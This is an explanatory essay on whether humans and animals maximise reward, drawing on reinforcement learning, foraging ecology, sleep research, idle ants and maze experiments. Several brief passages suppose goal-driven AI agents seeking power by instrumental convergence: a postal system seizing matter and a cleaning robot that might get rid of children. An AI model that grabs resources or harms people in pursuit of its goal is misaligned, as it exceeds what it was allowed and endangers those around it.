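# Are animals and humans reward maximisers? What their idle behaviour shows

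## The claim, and what "maximising reward" can mean

In psychology, a reward is an event that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely. A rat presses a lever, food drops into its tray, and the rat presses the lever again. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a reward is a number that a program receives at each step, and the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A reward maximiser is an agent whose choices bring it the most total reward possible, given what it knows and can do.

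Psychologists, economists and behavioural biologists have long asked whether people and other animals fit that description. They often use experiments, because an experimenter who sets the rewards can work out which choice is best. Another approach is to study idle behaviour, which is what an animal or person does when no urgent need or outside demand determines its activity. Dogs sleep, mice run in wheels, and people watch television or, in a few cases, memorise the digits of pi. All of them could be gathering food or money instead, and some writers take this as evidence that living things do not maximise reward at all.

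The psychologist's and the programmer's ideas of reward share a history. The word "reinforcement" entered the study of learning through the English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes in dogs, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, and in the mid-twentieth century Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine. In a machine, pleasure and pain are represented by a number. A vacuum-cleaning robot, for example, might receive a high number for getting back to its station quickly. The designer can use that number to stand for anything, whereas an animal's reward in an experiment is a particular thing, such as food. Much of the trouble with the argument from idleness comes from this difference.

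### The argument from idle behaviour

*The Mind in the Wheel*, by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold (2025), makes the argument as part of a theory of motivation. In this theory, the mind is a collection of control systems called governors. Each governor works like a thermostat. It compares a reading, such as body temperature, with a set point and pushes for actions that will reduce the difference, called the error, to zero. Since one body cannot do everything at once, the governors compete to control what it does next, and those with larger errors have more influence. When every error is near zero, there is little motivation to act. The bloggers give the example of a person on a beach in Tahiti with a drink in hand, who is content to stay there. They conclude that humans "and all other biological intelligences" minimise errors and do not maximise reward.

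They also note that humans, dogs, deer, mice and squid do not appear to spend all their spare time working for more resources and power. Even people, who can plan unusually far ahead, often spend it watching television. The series also uses the digits of pi in a different example. Slime Mold Time Mold list memorising a hundred of them, learning Japanese and becoming a famous author among the projects that people find hard because no governor votes for them.

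Written out in premises, the argument from idle behaviour is this:

1. Humans, dogs, mice and other animals do not spend their free time gathering resources.
2. A reward maximiser would.
3. Therefore humans, dogs, mice and other animals are not reward maximisers.
4. Therefore their motivation has some other, non-maximising architecture.

Premise 1 is fairly safe. The National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane* reports that when the biologist Joan Herbers pooled records of foraging time in 1980, she found that all kinds of creatures spend most of their time apparently doing nothing. But the premise has to mean that animals gather less than they profitably could. "Not every second" is too weak to count against reward maximisation, because even an animal that gathered as much as it could would need to sleep.

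The step from 3 to 4 is weaker than it looks, because an agent can be built to maximise something and still do it badly. The essay *A "Failure to Evaluate Return-on-Time" Fallacy* imagines a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever, and who trains by watching re-runs of an old television cartoon. He may pick up a joke or two, but the opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative he gave up) might be an evening of writing and performing his own material. A reply to that essay, *Humans are not automatically strategic*, compares such people to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. The psychologist Tom Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, makes the same point about goals in general. People have not discovered a cure for cancer, but it would be wrong to infer that they do not care about one, because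 the limit is their ability. The definition of a reward maximiser allows for such limits with the words "given what it knows and can do". They have to be ruled out before a wasted evening can show that someone is not a maximiser.

Slime Mold Time Mold present the argument in a different order. They first assert that animals are minimisers, then use the dogs and the television to answer an objection from instrumental convergence. According to this objection, even an agent that only wants to keep its errors at zero would stockpile power and resources for future need, because these help with almost any goal. The bloggers reply that animals are agents of this kind and do not stockpile them. Animals seek more power mainly when they lack the means to satisfy their drives.

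That answer casts doubt on premise 2. The reason to expect a maximiser to hoard is instrumental convergence. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* states this principle without restriction, saying that any goal-driven agent will try to gain power in order to finish its main task, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. An error-minimiser is also a goal-driven agent. If the principle applies to it, a sleeping dog is as puzzling for the thermostat theory as for the reward theory. If the principle stops applying once an agent has enough power to correct its errors, the argument needs a reason why a maximiser could never have enough. A reader who commented on the essay raised a related problem for minimisers. The essay describes an imaginary postal system that minimises delivery time and goes to sleep once nobody sends packages. The reader asked why it would not seize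 as much matter as possible, to make certain that nobody ever sent one again.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, in his newsletter Experimental History, called the series the most provocative thing he had read about psychology since he became a psychologist, and added that it was probably wrong. Byrnes (2025), in *Re SMTM*, agrees that animals have innate drives and thinks identifying them should be the top priority of neuroscience and psychology. But he rejects control theory as a grand theory of the brain and defends the view that brains do reinforcement learning. One can therefore accept the drives without accepting step 4.

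A related argument starts from laboratory psychology. The behaviourists John Watson and, later, B. F. Skinner tried to explain behaviour by the stimuli and reinforcements that came before it. Edward Tolman's rats then learned their way round mazes with no food in them, and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built a theory of human motivation on three inner needs: autonomy, competence and close relationships. People and many other animals enjoy play, and people enjoy reading, although neither is likely to lead to food or money. This may seem to show that they are after something other than reward.

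Idle behaviour shows only that animals and humans do not maximise *outside* reward. Psychologists speak of intrinsic reward when an activity itself produces the reward, and an agent could maximise a total that includes it. Play and reading may also be useful. Play lets a child try out a way of acting without committing to it, and it builds trust between playmates. Reading may be a low-effort way of exploring. The essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that both play and sleep are useful to animals as means to other ends. A pastime with no use of its own could also be a side effect of whatever produces some useful habit. These replies are plausible, but they are very easy to make. Someone determined enough can find a hidden use for almost anything, and it is hard to say what observation would show that there was none.

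### Fitness, resources, return and utility

Suppose a man with a secure job could earn overtime pay this evening but watches television for three hours instead. Whether he has failed to maximise depends on which quantity he is supposed to maximise, and people who use the word have meant at least four different ones.

Biologists would think first of fitness. A fitness maximiser makes the choices that yield the most surviving copies of its genes, and the man on the sofa is almost certainly not one. He could be looking for a partner or donating to a sperm bank instead. But evolutionary theory gives little reason to expect him to maximise fitness. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

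The reasoning behind the formula is that a drive spread if individuals with it left more descendants than those without it. Their offspring inherited the drive, but not a calculation about descendants. The drive keeps working the same way after circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effect that made it spread. Contraception is the standard example. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception satisfy the desire without having a child, and they do not feel that anything has gone wrong.

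The essay *In Praise of Boredom* extends the point from sex to boredom, arguing that what evolved as a means became an end in itself for the people who inherited it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives a similar account of junk food. Human ancestors had to eat before they were clever, and it was easier for evolution to link taste buds to an existing reward system than to link reward to a concept as complicated as nutrition. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* generalises the idea. A slow outer criterion, such as death or reproductive fitness, trains a fast inner one, which may be misguided. Reward is an inner criterion, so the couple, the eater of junk food and the man on the sofa may all be maximising reward even though they are doing badly by the standard of fitness.

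A resource maximiser, by contrast, gathers as much food, money, territory or power as it can. By this measure the man's evening is a failure, because he gives up three hours of overtime pay. It could be justified only if he is so tired that working tonight would lose him more tomorrow.

Return is the quantity that reinforcement-learning researchers have in mind. It is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted:

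Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the step taken at time t, and Gₜ is the return from that time on. The discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks each reward more for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the return it can expect on average.

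Whether an evening of television maximises the man's reward depends on his patience, γ. Let one step be an hour, and suppose (the figures are invented) that an hour of television is worth 3 to him and an hour of overtime −1, because it is tedious. Spending the extra money will bring him a single reward of 20, a hundred hours later. With γ = 0.99, the television is worth 3 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99²), or about 8.9, and the overtime is worth −1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99²) + 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 4.4, so a maximiser watches television. With γ = 0.999, the television is worth about 9.0 and the overtime about 15.1, so a maximiser goes to work. Only the man's patience differs between the two calculations, and nobody could see that difference by looking at him.

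Economists often make a still weaker claim, that an agent's choices have a utility representation. This is a function that assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses as if maximising it. For a finite list of options, such a function exists whenever the agent can rank any two of them and the rankings never run in a circle. Each option's score can be the number of options, including itself, that the agent likes no better. If the man prefers television to overtime, television scores 2 and overtime 1. If he had gone to work instead, the scores could be reversed, so no single evening can rule out a utility representation. Several evenings could, if he took television over a walk, a walk over overtime, and overtime over television. Even when the function exists, it only summarises his choices and doesn't explain what produced them.

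That evening, therefore, the man is almost certainly not maximising fitness, and he is not maximising resources. He automatically counts as maximising utility. Whether he is maximising return depends on what he finds rewarding and how heavily he discounts the future.

### From reward to resources

Premise 2 is about reward maximisers, but it predicts the behaviour of a resource maximiser. That prediction follows only if resources bring reward and keep bringing it when the agent already has plenty. The extra reward, after discounting for delay, must also outweigh both the effort of getting the resource and the reward the agent could have had by doing something else.

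Any of these can fail. Slime Mold Time Mold explain why money often motivates people so little. Five dollars matters to someone who is starving because it buys cheese, but most people in a modern economy already have enough food and warmth, and money can't buy what they still lack, such as friendship or a feeling of importance. The bloggers offer this as part of the case for governors, but a reward maximiser with the same needs would lose interest in money for the same reason.

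Animals also value more of something less when they already have plenty, an effect that economists and psychologists call satiation. *Viewing animals as economic agents* gives the example of a bird that might prefer eleven berries to ten, but only negligibly. The same essay defends laziness, because an animal with limited time and energy behaves intelligently when it gets what it wants with as little effort as possible. *When is it Worth Working?* describes a model of rats working for water that includes both satiation and effort. The model has only two free parameters, one for the point at which a rat has had enough water and one for its dislike of the work. The rat in the model weighs the benefit of more water against the effort of getting it, and maximisation predicts that it will stop working.

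Elsewhere in their series, Slime Mold Time Mold object that value shifts with circumstances. A glass of water is worth a lot in the desert and very little beside a lake, and a heavy down coat is welcome in Saskatchewan in January but a burden in Arizona in summer. They take this as a reason not to build a mind around value. It is certainly a reason not to give water one fixed value, but the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent can make the reward depend on the agent's state as well as its action. Wearing the coat can then bring a positive reward in Saskatchewan and a negative one in Arizona.

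Slime Mold Time Mold argue directly for premise 2. They write that no amount of reward can ever be enough for a reward maximiser, which will always try to drive reward to infinity. This does not follow in general from the formula for return. If no single step can yield more than M, the return cannot exceed M + γM + γ²M + …, which equals M/(1 − γ), or 300 when M = 3 and γ = 0.99. An agent that already gets 3 an hour from lying on a beach, and can count on continuing to get it, has reached this maximum and gains nothing by standing up, so the tourist in Tahiti could be a perfect maximiser.

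Part of the worry survives, because extra resources can serve as insurance. If the drinks might run out, or somebody might take the beach, extra resources make it more likely that the 3s will continue, so a patient maximiser who could gather them easily would gather some. Whether it would gather more than dogs and people actually do depends on risks, effort and discounting, which premise 2 doesn't specify. Even a reward that a designer has specified exactly can leave open how the maximiser will behave. *Reward is not enough* (2022) discusses a robot that maximises cleanliness. Such a robot might acquire language and social skills to predict messes and encourage small children to make fewer of them, or it could get rid of the children.

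Anyone defending reward maximisation can use this freedom to explain away apparent counterexamples. They can say that the man on the sofa must have found television rewarding, or that his γ must have been low. Mathematicians have proved that some reward function always fits the behaviour, and usually a great many do. Because this defence would work whatever the man did, we learn nothing about him from it.

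The rival theory has the same difficulty. When Greenberg (2025) interviewed the bloggers on his podcast, in *A new paradigm for psychology research*, he compared their control systems to the circles upon circles that early astronomers could use to fit almost any orbit, and asked whether the theory was really making any claims. The bloggers granted that one can probably always construct an explanation in terms of control. They said that paradigms "can't be disproven" and should be tested by whether they lead to useful questions. That may be a fair standard for a research programme, but it doesn't help with step 3, which claims that something is false of dogs.

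We can test whether an animal or person maximises reward only if we decide what counts as reward before looking at the behaviour, and the cases that follow have to meet that rule. If the reward is whatever a man turns out to choose, nothing he does could refute the claim that he maximises it. If the reward is money and he cares about nothing else, turning down overtime refutes the claim, unless he was too tired to profit by it. If the reward is enjoyment, as he reports it hour by hour, then sitting through a programme he enjoys less than he would the book beside him counts against the claim, unless some later benefit makes up for it.

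Slime Mold Time Mold come close to following this rule when they argue that people do not maximise happiness. They point out that people often pass up things they know would make them happier, even when those things are easy to do. This counts against happiness because happiness can be named as the reward beforehand, but it does not count against every other kind of reward. The rule applies equally to governors. Inferring a set point for television from the man's three hours of watching does not explain why he watched.

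## Animals that rest for most of the day

To judge whether a resting lion should be hunting instead, biologists measure hours, food and energy, because they cannot ask the lion how rewarding it finds the rest. Their basic record is the time budget, the share of the day that an animal spends on each kind of activity.

The records Joan Herbers pooled for her survey surprised her. Even shrews, reputed to be always hungry, spend only about a fifth of their time foraging and 68 per cent resting. Lions are active for less than a quarter of the time, browsing moose for about 48 per cent and migrating caribou for about 80 per cent, according to the National Wildlife Federation. Herbers suggested that the busier animals may need to eat huge amounts to get enough of a scarce nutrient such as sodium.

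These percentages depend on what the observer counts as rest. Li, Huang and Huang (2020), in *Behavioral adjustments and support use of François' langur in limestone habitat*, followed a small group of leaf-eating monkeys in southern China for 1,045.5 hours, from when the monkeys left their sleeping site until they returned. They counted a langur as resting if it had not moved for at least 30 seconds, or if it was out of sight in a known place. By this measure, the langurs rested for 59.7 per cent of the day. The figure is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because a hidden monkey may be doing something else. The researchers recorded grooming, sunbathing and huddling separately from rest, and the langurs did much more of these in December than in October. Rest alone fell from 79.8 per cent in October to 26.4 per cent in December, but rest and these activities together fell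 only from 80.5 to 58.9 per cent.

Food makes a large difference to how long macaques rest. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal Change in Activity Rhythms and Time Budgets of Tibetan Macaques*, scanned a group that found all its own food 1,872 times. The monkeys spent 32 per cent of their time resting and 29 per cent foraging. An earlier study of a group that people fed found 60 per cent resting and 15 per cent foraging. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but Barbary macaques in poor habitat also spend more time collecting food and less time resting, as Kluiver, de Jong and colleagues (2022) note in *Personality as a Predictor of Time-Activity Budget in Lion-Tailed Macaques*. Some of a macaque's rest therefore seems to be spare time, which it gives up when food is harder to get.

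A pet dog asleep on the carpet resembles the fed macaques. Its owner feeds it whether or not it does anything, so searching the garden for scraps would add little to its diet. A stray dog that lives on refuse would be a better test of whether dogs pass up resources, but an observer would still need to know how much food the stray was ignoring and how much effort it would have taken to fetch.

### Full stomachs

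The simplest explanation for a resting predator is that it is full. Digesting prey can take longer than catching and eating it, and the predator can rest while it digests. Suppose catching and eating a meal takes an hour, digesting it takes four hours, and prey is so common that searching takes no time. The predator can then keep its gut full by hunting and eating for one hour in every four, which leaves three hours spare. In general, the largest share of time that can be spare is 1 − b/c, where b is the time needed to catch and eat a meal and c is the time needed to digest it. When prey is scarcer, searching uses up some of the spare time, and none is left once searching, catching and eating together take as long as digestion.

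The ecologist Jonathan Jeschke presented this model in *When carnivores are "full and lazy"* (2007). He also compared how much carnivorous birds and mammals killed in the wild with how much they needed. Averaged across 16 species, the animals met their needs in 88 per cent of the recorded cases, and in 61 per cent they killed over a tenth more than they needed. Wolves fell short in only one of 38 cases, while Arctic skuas, which are seabirds, fell short in both recorded cases.

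This explanation fits lions particularly well. A lion can eat 66 pounds of meat at a sitting and then lie around for several days digesting it. Jeschke cites an earlier field study in which lions with abundant prey ate only slightly more than lions in a neighbouring area. They had no room for the meat that more hunting would have brought them.

The biologist Edward O. Wilson's "principle of stringency" may explain why lions haven't evolved a faster gut. It holds that animals' budgets of time and energy evolve to fit the hardest periods they face. A big gut uses a lot of energy, and in a lean season the animal cannot fill it. Jeschke reports that many vertebrates can enlarge their guts by only about 20 to 40 per cent within days, while the food supply can vary much more. An animal whose gut suits the lean season will therefore have spare time in a good one. Jeschke concedes that the principle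 leaves out stored fat. A patient maximiser might use a good season to fatten up for a bad one, so a full stomach completely explains a lion's idleness only if more fat would do it little good.

### The best time to stop

An animal may do best to stop foraging even when it could eat more. Suppose that t hours of foraging bring in 12√t units of food, with each further hour yielding less because the animal takes the easiest food first. Suppose also that the energy used and danger faced in each hour offset 3 units of food. The net gain is then 12√t − 3t.

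| Hours of foraging | Food | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

After t hours of foraging, food comes in at 6/√t units an hour. This rate falls to 3, the hourly loss from foraging, when t is 4, so the best choice is to forage for four hours. If the animal has nothing else worth doing, a perfect maximiser rests for the other 20. Foraging for nine hours would bring in 50% more food but reduce the net gain from 12 to 9, because the extra loss would be greater than the extra food. An observer who counted only food would therefore wrongly conclude that the animal was wasting most of its day.

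The macaques that people fed foraged less, which the example does not yet explain. If food becomes twice as easy to find, so that t hours bring in 24√t units, the best choice rises from four hours to 16, because each hour brings in more food. Satiation can account for the difference. If the animal can use only 24 units a day, four hours is still the best choice when food is scarce, but one hour is enough when it is plentiful.

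### Energy maximisers and time minimisers

The ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished energy maximisers, which get as much energy as they can in the time available for foraging, from time minimisers, which get a fixed amount of energy in as little time as possible.

An animal might need 600 units of food a day and have 12 hours of daylight to find it. If it finds 100 units an hour, a time minimiser stops after six hours, while an energy maximiser continues until dark and collects 1,200 units. If it finds food twice as fast, the time minimiser stops after three hours, while the energy maximiser still works for 12.

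A time minimiser may gain more from guarding its young, finding a mate or staying out of danger than from getting more food. While it is foraging, it wants the most food per hour, just as an energy maximiser does. Stephens, in *Foraging Theory*, describes a large body of evidence that foraging animals tend to choose more food in less time, which fits both types. He adds that animals also prefer immediate food, a preference the traditional models leave out.

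An animal that gets the most food per hour can look wasteful. In *Crows, orcas, Nazis, maximization, competition*, the pseudonymous blogger dog-envier describes killer whales off South Africa that kill a dozen or more sharks in a day, eat the livers and leave the rest. The blogger thought the whales could have eaten the whole shark and raised larger groups, but acknowledged that this might be wrong. Shark livers are large and fatty, so if another shark is easy to catch, a killer whale may gain more energy per hour by eating its liver than by finishing the first carcass.

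An animal can rest a great deal without working out the best time to stop looking for food. In *Time resources and laziness in animals*, Herbers (1981) modelled an animal that starts looking for food when it feels hungry and stops when it is full. She compared this to a thermostat and deliberately left out any calculation of what would be best. For many combinations of food supply and activity level, the model animal spent less time looking for food than doing other things.

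Slime Mold Time Mold's governors also work like thermostats, and Herbers's model shows that such a mechanism could produce a lazy animal. But maximisation could produce one too, as the four-hour forager shows. This is a problem for the argument from idle behaviour, because we cannot tell from an animal's hours of rest which of the two explains its behaviour.

### Heat, wear and danger

Activity has some drawbacks that don't depend on how full an animal is, such as heat. Leaf-eaters such as langurs rely on bacteria to ferment their food, which generates heat, and moving about generates more. Li and colleagues found that langurs rested more when the air was warmer. However, their method may exaggerate the link, because it counted hidden langurs as resting and langurs tended to hide around midday.

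Activity may also wear the body out. Huang Zhi-Yong, a bee researcher, told the National Wildlife Federation's reporter that a worker bee's flight muscles contain a fixed supply of fuel and that the bee dies after about 500 miles, whether it flies them in five days or eight weeks. An unnecessary flight would then shorten its life even if food were unlimited. *Optimization of short-term animal behaviour and the currency of time* (Tolkamp, Emmans and colleagues, 2002) considers the more general idea that burning fuel damages the body, so an animal may have only a certain amount to burn in its lifetime. If this is right, every active hour uses up some of that amount, which a time budget does not record. An observer cannot confirm this premise about ageing by watching animals rest.

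Animals may also rest to avoid predators, since they can be caught while looking for food. This explains much more of the rest in some species than in others. Jeschke points out that some animals have no predators, and that the rest are not always near a predator and can often tell when one is close. An adult lion lying in the open is probably not hiding from predators. Resting in an exposed place can even be more dangerous than looking for food.

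### Sleep and the wildebeest

Sleep differs from other rest because animals seem to need some of it, however much they could gain by staying awake. The blue wildebeest of southern Africa seemed to be an exception, because the zoologist Richard Estes had reported that a bull guarding his harem during the mating season neither ate nor rested.

Malungo, Gravett and colleagues (2023), in *Male blue wildebeest increase activity during the rut*, tested this by implanting motion sensors in the necks and hind legs of four dominant bulls. They counted a five-minute period as inactive only if both sensors recorded no movement for most of it. On average, the bulls were inactive for 0.64 hours a day before the rut, 0.88 during it and 2.57 after it. The bulls did rest during the rut, mostly between four and six in the morning, when people were unlikely to be watching.

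Bulls rested slightly more during the rut than in the weeks before it, even though their time is most valuable during the rut, when an hour's inattention could mean missing a chance to mate. If they rested only when they had nothing better to do, they should have rested much less during the rut than before it. This suggests that they need a minimum amount of rest no matter what they miss by resting, and that the long rests after the rut are partly recovery. The researchers also favour recovery, though the bulls may simply have had less to gain from activity once the mating was over.

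The evidence has weaknesses besides the small number of animals. The strict definition of inactivity probably missed some rest. The weather cooled over the three months, although temperature predicted inactivity poorly. The researchers also identified the rut partly from the movement data, using a rise in activity to mark its start and a rise in inactivity to help mark its end. Some of the contrast between the periods therefore comes from where they drew the boundaries.

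Some birds cut their sleep much further. Malungo and colleagues cite research on great frigatebirds, which go from 12.8 hours of sleep a day to 0.7 during long flights, and on male pectoral sandpipers, which give up much of their sleep during three weeks of competition for females. These birds evidently sleep less when time becomes more valuable, as we would expect of a maximiser. The frigatebird's usual 12.8 hours are harder to explain, since it can manage on 0.7 for a while.

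Rial, Canellas and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Birth of the Mammalian Sleep* that the main function of sleep is to keep an animal still for part of the day. They argue that early mammals had eyes so sensitive that daylight could damage them, and that sleep kept them in their burrows until dark. As evidence that sleep does not simply make up for time spent awake, they cite Randy Gardner, who stayed awake for 264 hours and then slept for about 15, 10 and 9 hours over the next three days. Other researchers reply that sleep is deeper after a long period of wakefulness, so fewer hours are enough. Rial and colleagues object that this reply is almost impossible to refute. Their own proposal is speculative, but if it is right, much of a modern dog's sleep may be left over from a time when daylight could damage its ancestors' eyes.

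### Idle ants

Some ants in a colony work while others hardly ever do, and neither full stomachs nor tiredness easily explains the difference. Daniel Charbonneau and Anna Dornhaus, entomologists at the University of Arizona, studied a small brown ant called *Temnothorax rugatulus*. They marked every ant in five laboratory colonies with dots of paint and filmed them for five minutes, six times a day, for two weeks. *Slacker Ants* (2015) reports that 71.9 per cent of the workers were inactive at least half the time, and that the researchers never saw 25.1 per cent of them work. The films covered only about seven hours of the fortnight, so the researchers could have missed an ant that worked occasionally. Still, the same ants tended to be idle again and again, and Charbonneau told Lab Manager, a trade magazine, that "we found laziness to be a behavior in itself".

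The idle ants may be a reserve. Spare workers allow a colony to respond quickly when its need for labour changes, for example during an attack, according to Science Focus, a magazine from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The scientists tested this idea with the biologist Takao Sasaki by removing workers from *Temnothorax* colonies and observing how the colonies coped. A team led by Gene Robinson did a similar test with honeybees, catching those that came to a feeder at the busiest time, which removed many of the most active foragers. Mental Floss reports that the less active bees became more active, as expected.

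A reserve of idle ants could benefit the colony even if most of them never worked. The colony has to feed them, but it might lose far more if it ran short of workers in an emergency. To judge whether a quarter of the colony is the right size for a reserve, an observer would have to measure how often emergencies happen and how much an idle ant eats. Worker ants pass on their genes mostly by helping relatives reproduce, so an ant that does nothing for two weeks may still be doing well in terms of fitness if the reserve benefits its colony.

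Idleness has a more immediate use in fire ants. Daniel Goldman, a physicist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues found that 30 per cent of the ants did 70 per cent of the digging when a colony tunnelled. The tunnels are narrow and jam easily, so it helps if some ants take a break when they meet a pile-up, according to *The Secret to Ant Efficiency Is Idleness*, a New York Times article. The colony might dig less if every ant dug at once.

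### Crows that stayed where they were

American crows puzzled researchers by not taking an opportunity to breed. In many crow families, grown birds stay with a breeding pair and help raise its young. One explanation is that all the good territories are taken. If so, these birds should leave to breed as soon as territories become vacant.

In late summer 2002, West Nile virus reached a population of marked crows in Stillwater, Oklahoma, and killed about 42 per cent of the adults within six weeks. In *American Crow responses to habitat desaturation by West Nile virus*, Caffrey checked whether unpaired survivors moved into the empty territories. They did not move in as theory predicted. She thought their odd behaviour and posture suggested grief. Her paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

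A separate study supports part of her account. In *Effects of West Nile Virus Mortality on Social Structure*, Clark, Robinson and McGowan (2006) used long-term records of crow families in Ithaca, New York, where more than 35 per cent of the birds in well-known families died or disappeared in each of two successive years. They predicted that helpers would leave to breed, families would shrink, breeders would be younger on average, and more pairs would have no helpers. Yet they found no significant fall in family size, the frequency of helping or the average age of breeders, and crows filled the vacancies "very slowly". Most of the changes suggested that further years of heavy deaths would alter the crows' social life, so the theory may describe a real influence that is too weak to have a significant effect within two years.

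According to dog-envier, the Oklahoma crows refute any simple picture of animals as fitness maximisers. The two studies count more directly against the idea that only a shortage of space kept young crows at home. An empty territory may be worth little to a crow that would have to leave its group to occupy it. *Human-Caused High Direct Mortality in Birds* describes research on Australian magpies in which fewer than half of the young birds that left their parents' territory within a year survived, compared with 70 per cent of those that stayed for two years and nearly all of the few that stayed for four. The magpies that stayed may have had better territories to begin with, so staying may not have caused the whole difference. Nobody measured what the crows would have gained by moving, so we cannot say whether staying was a mistake.

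### Rest without a known function

Herbers defined laziness as idle time that has no function. The biologist Paul Sherman replied that a resting animal is still subject to natural selection, and that everything an animal does ought to contribute to its reproduction. Later research has often found a function for apparent idleness. For instance, a sand scorpion standing motionless in the Mojave Desert is feeling for the footsteps of insects. But Sherman's statement is a research principle, and biologists who follow it by looking for a function may not find one in every case.

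Some kinds of rest have good explanations. A lion with several days' meat in its stomach has little reason to hunt, and a monkey that people feed has little reason to forage. The wildebeest bulls probably needed to recover. The reserve theory is a plausible explanation for idle ants, though it does not yet show that a colony needs so many of them.

Some rest is still unexplained. Rial and colleagues write that zoologists are often puzzled when an animal spends part of its day "idling without recognizable function", even though it could be feeding or breeding. They think the principle of stringency solves the puzzle, because an animal adapted to hard times has spare hours in good ones. This explains why the animal has spare time, but not why it rests instead of courting another mate.

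Rial and colleagues also suggest that people and animals need waking rest much as they need sleep, and find it pleasant for that reason. Their evidence is mainly cultural and includes school breaks, holidays and limits on lorry drivers' working hours. They admit that retired people can idle more or less indefinitely, which is hard to explain if rest satisfies a need.

Herbers thinks that some animals lie in the shade because they prefer it to being active. If so, rest is an intrinsic reward for them. A researcher could test this by making an animal work for a comfortable place to lie down and measuring how much food it would give up to get there.

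## Animals that run, explore and work when they need nothing

A lion lying in the shade saves energy, but a mouse in a running wheel uses energy, gets no food for it and ends up where it started. Well-fed animals do many things like this, and more than one theory of motivation has trouble explaining them. A resource maximiser would have no reason to do them. Slime Mold Time Mold's error-minimiser should also have little motivation to do anything once it has enough food, water and warmth, unless some further governor pushes it to run or explore.

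Perhaps such an animal is not maximising anything and runs or explores out of habit. It might be gathering information or practising a skill that will be useful later. The activity could also be intrinsically rewarding, in which case the animal may be maximising reward while it runs. The last two explanations are compatible, since an animal can benefit from an activity that it does only because it is rewarding.

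### Running wheels

Some researchers have suspected that wheel running is a symptom of captivity, like the pacing of a caged zoo animal. Meijer and Robbers (2014), in *Wheel running in the wild*, tested this by putting wheels where wild mice lived, in a green part of a town and in dunes closed to the public. Each wheel stood in a frame that any animal up to the size of a rat could enter and leave. A tray of food attracted animals, a sensor detected the wheel's movements, and a camera filmed whatever was moving it.

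The researchers recorded mice running 734 times in the town over two years and 232 times in the dunes over 20 months. A fifth of the mice's runs lasted more than a minute, and the longest lasted 18 minutes. Shrews, rats, frogs and slugs also turned the wheels, some probably by accident. But mice and some of the shrews, rats and frogs left the wheels and came back within minutes to run again.

The food might have been the attraction, so the researchers stopped supplying it in the town for more than a year. Far fewer animals came, but the researchers still recorded 62 runs by mice, 36 of them by mice so small that they had probably never found food there. The proportion of visits that included running rose by 42 per cent. This doesn't show that mice had become keener on the wheel, because animals that came only to eat would have stopped coming, leaving a larger share of runners. The researchers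 also counted runs, not individual mice, so a few mice may account for many of the runs.

These results make it hard to dismiss wheel running as a product of the cage. One way to test whether running is a reward is to make an animal work for it, as G. H. Collier and E. Hirsch did with 21 rats in a 1971 experiment summarised by the Animal Welfare Institute. Each rat had to press a bar a set number of times before it could run for as long as it chose. As the experimenters raised the number of presses, the rats pressed more and ran less overall, but they ran for longer each time.

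Running was a reward for these rats in the psychologist's sense, because they pressed a bar to get it. When running took more effort to earn, they also responded as we would expect a maximiser to. But an animal could respond sensibly to the added effort without maximising anything. To check whether the rats got the most from their effort, an experimenter would have to know how much each minute of running was worth to them.

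Gathering information for future use doesn't explain wheel running well, since a mouse learns almost nothing about its surroundings by running on the spot. The exercise itself may be useful, as most of the wild runners were young and could have been building strength or practising. Running may also have become rewarding because it usually takes a mouse somewhere, and a wheel provides the same reward even though the mouse goes nowhere. Neither experiment tested these ideas.

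### Mazes with little or nothing to find

In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, some hungry rats found food at the end of a maze every day. Others found none there for ten days and made many wrong turns. When food appeared for them on the eleventh day, they needed only one more day to make about as few errors as the rats that had always found it. They had evidently learned the layout while exploring without food, which psychologists call latent learning.

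Around 1950, Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles with parts such as a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys learned to take the puzzles apart even though they got no food for it. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to handle things. This was an early version of the idea of intrinsic motivation, which psychologists later tested in people by paying them.

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, left mice alone with a much more complicated maze, a labyrinth of dark tunnels with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. A tunnel connected it to an ordinary cage with food and bedding. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day, and a port at one dead end gave them a drop when they poked it, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had water in the cage and could get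 none in the labyrinth. The researchers opened the connecting tunnel in the evening and filmed each mouse for seven hours. Their analysis excluded one mouse that barely entered the labyrinth.

All the thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks they could usually run straight to it from the entrance, which meant choosing correctly at six junctions in a row. They still went off to explore after 90 per cent of their drinks, and exploring took up 84 per cent of their time in the labyrinth. Although the labyrinth contained nothing the other mice needed, they spent 44 per cent of the night in it, compared with 47 per cent for the thirsty mice.

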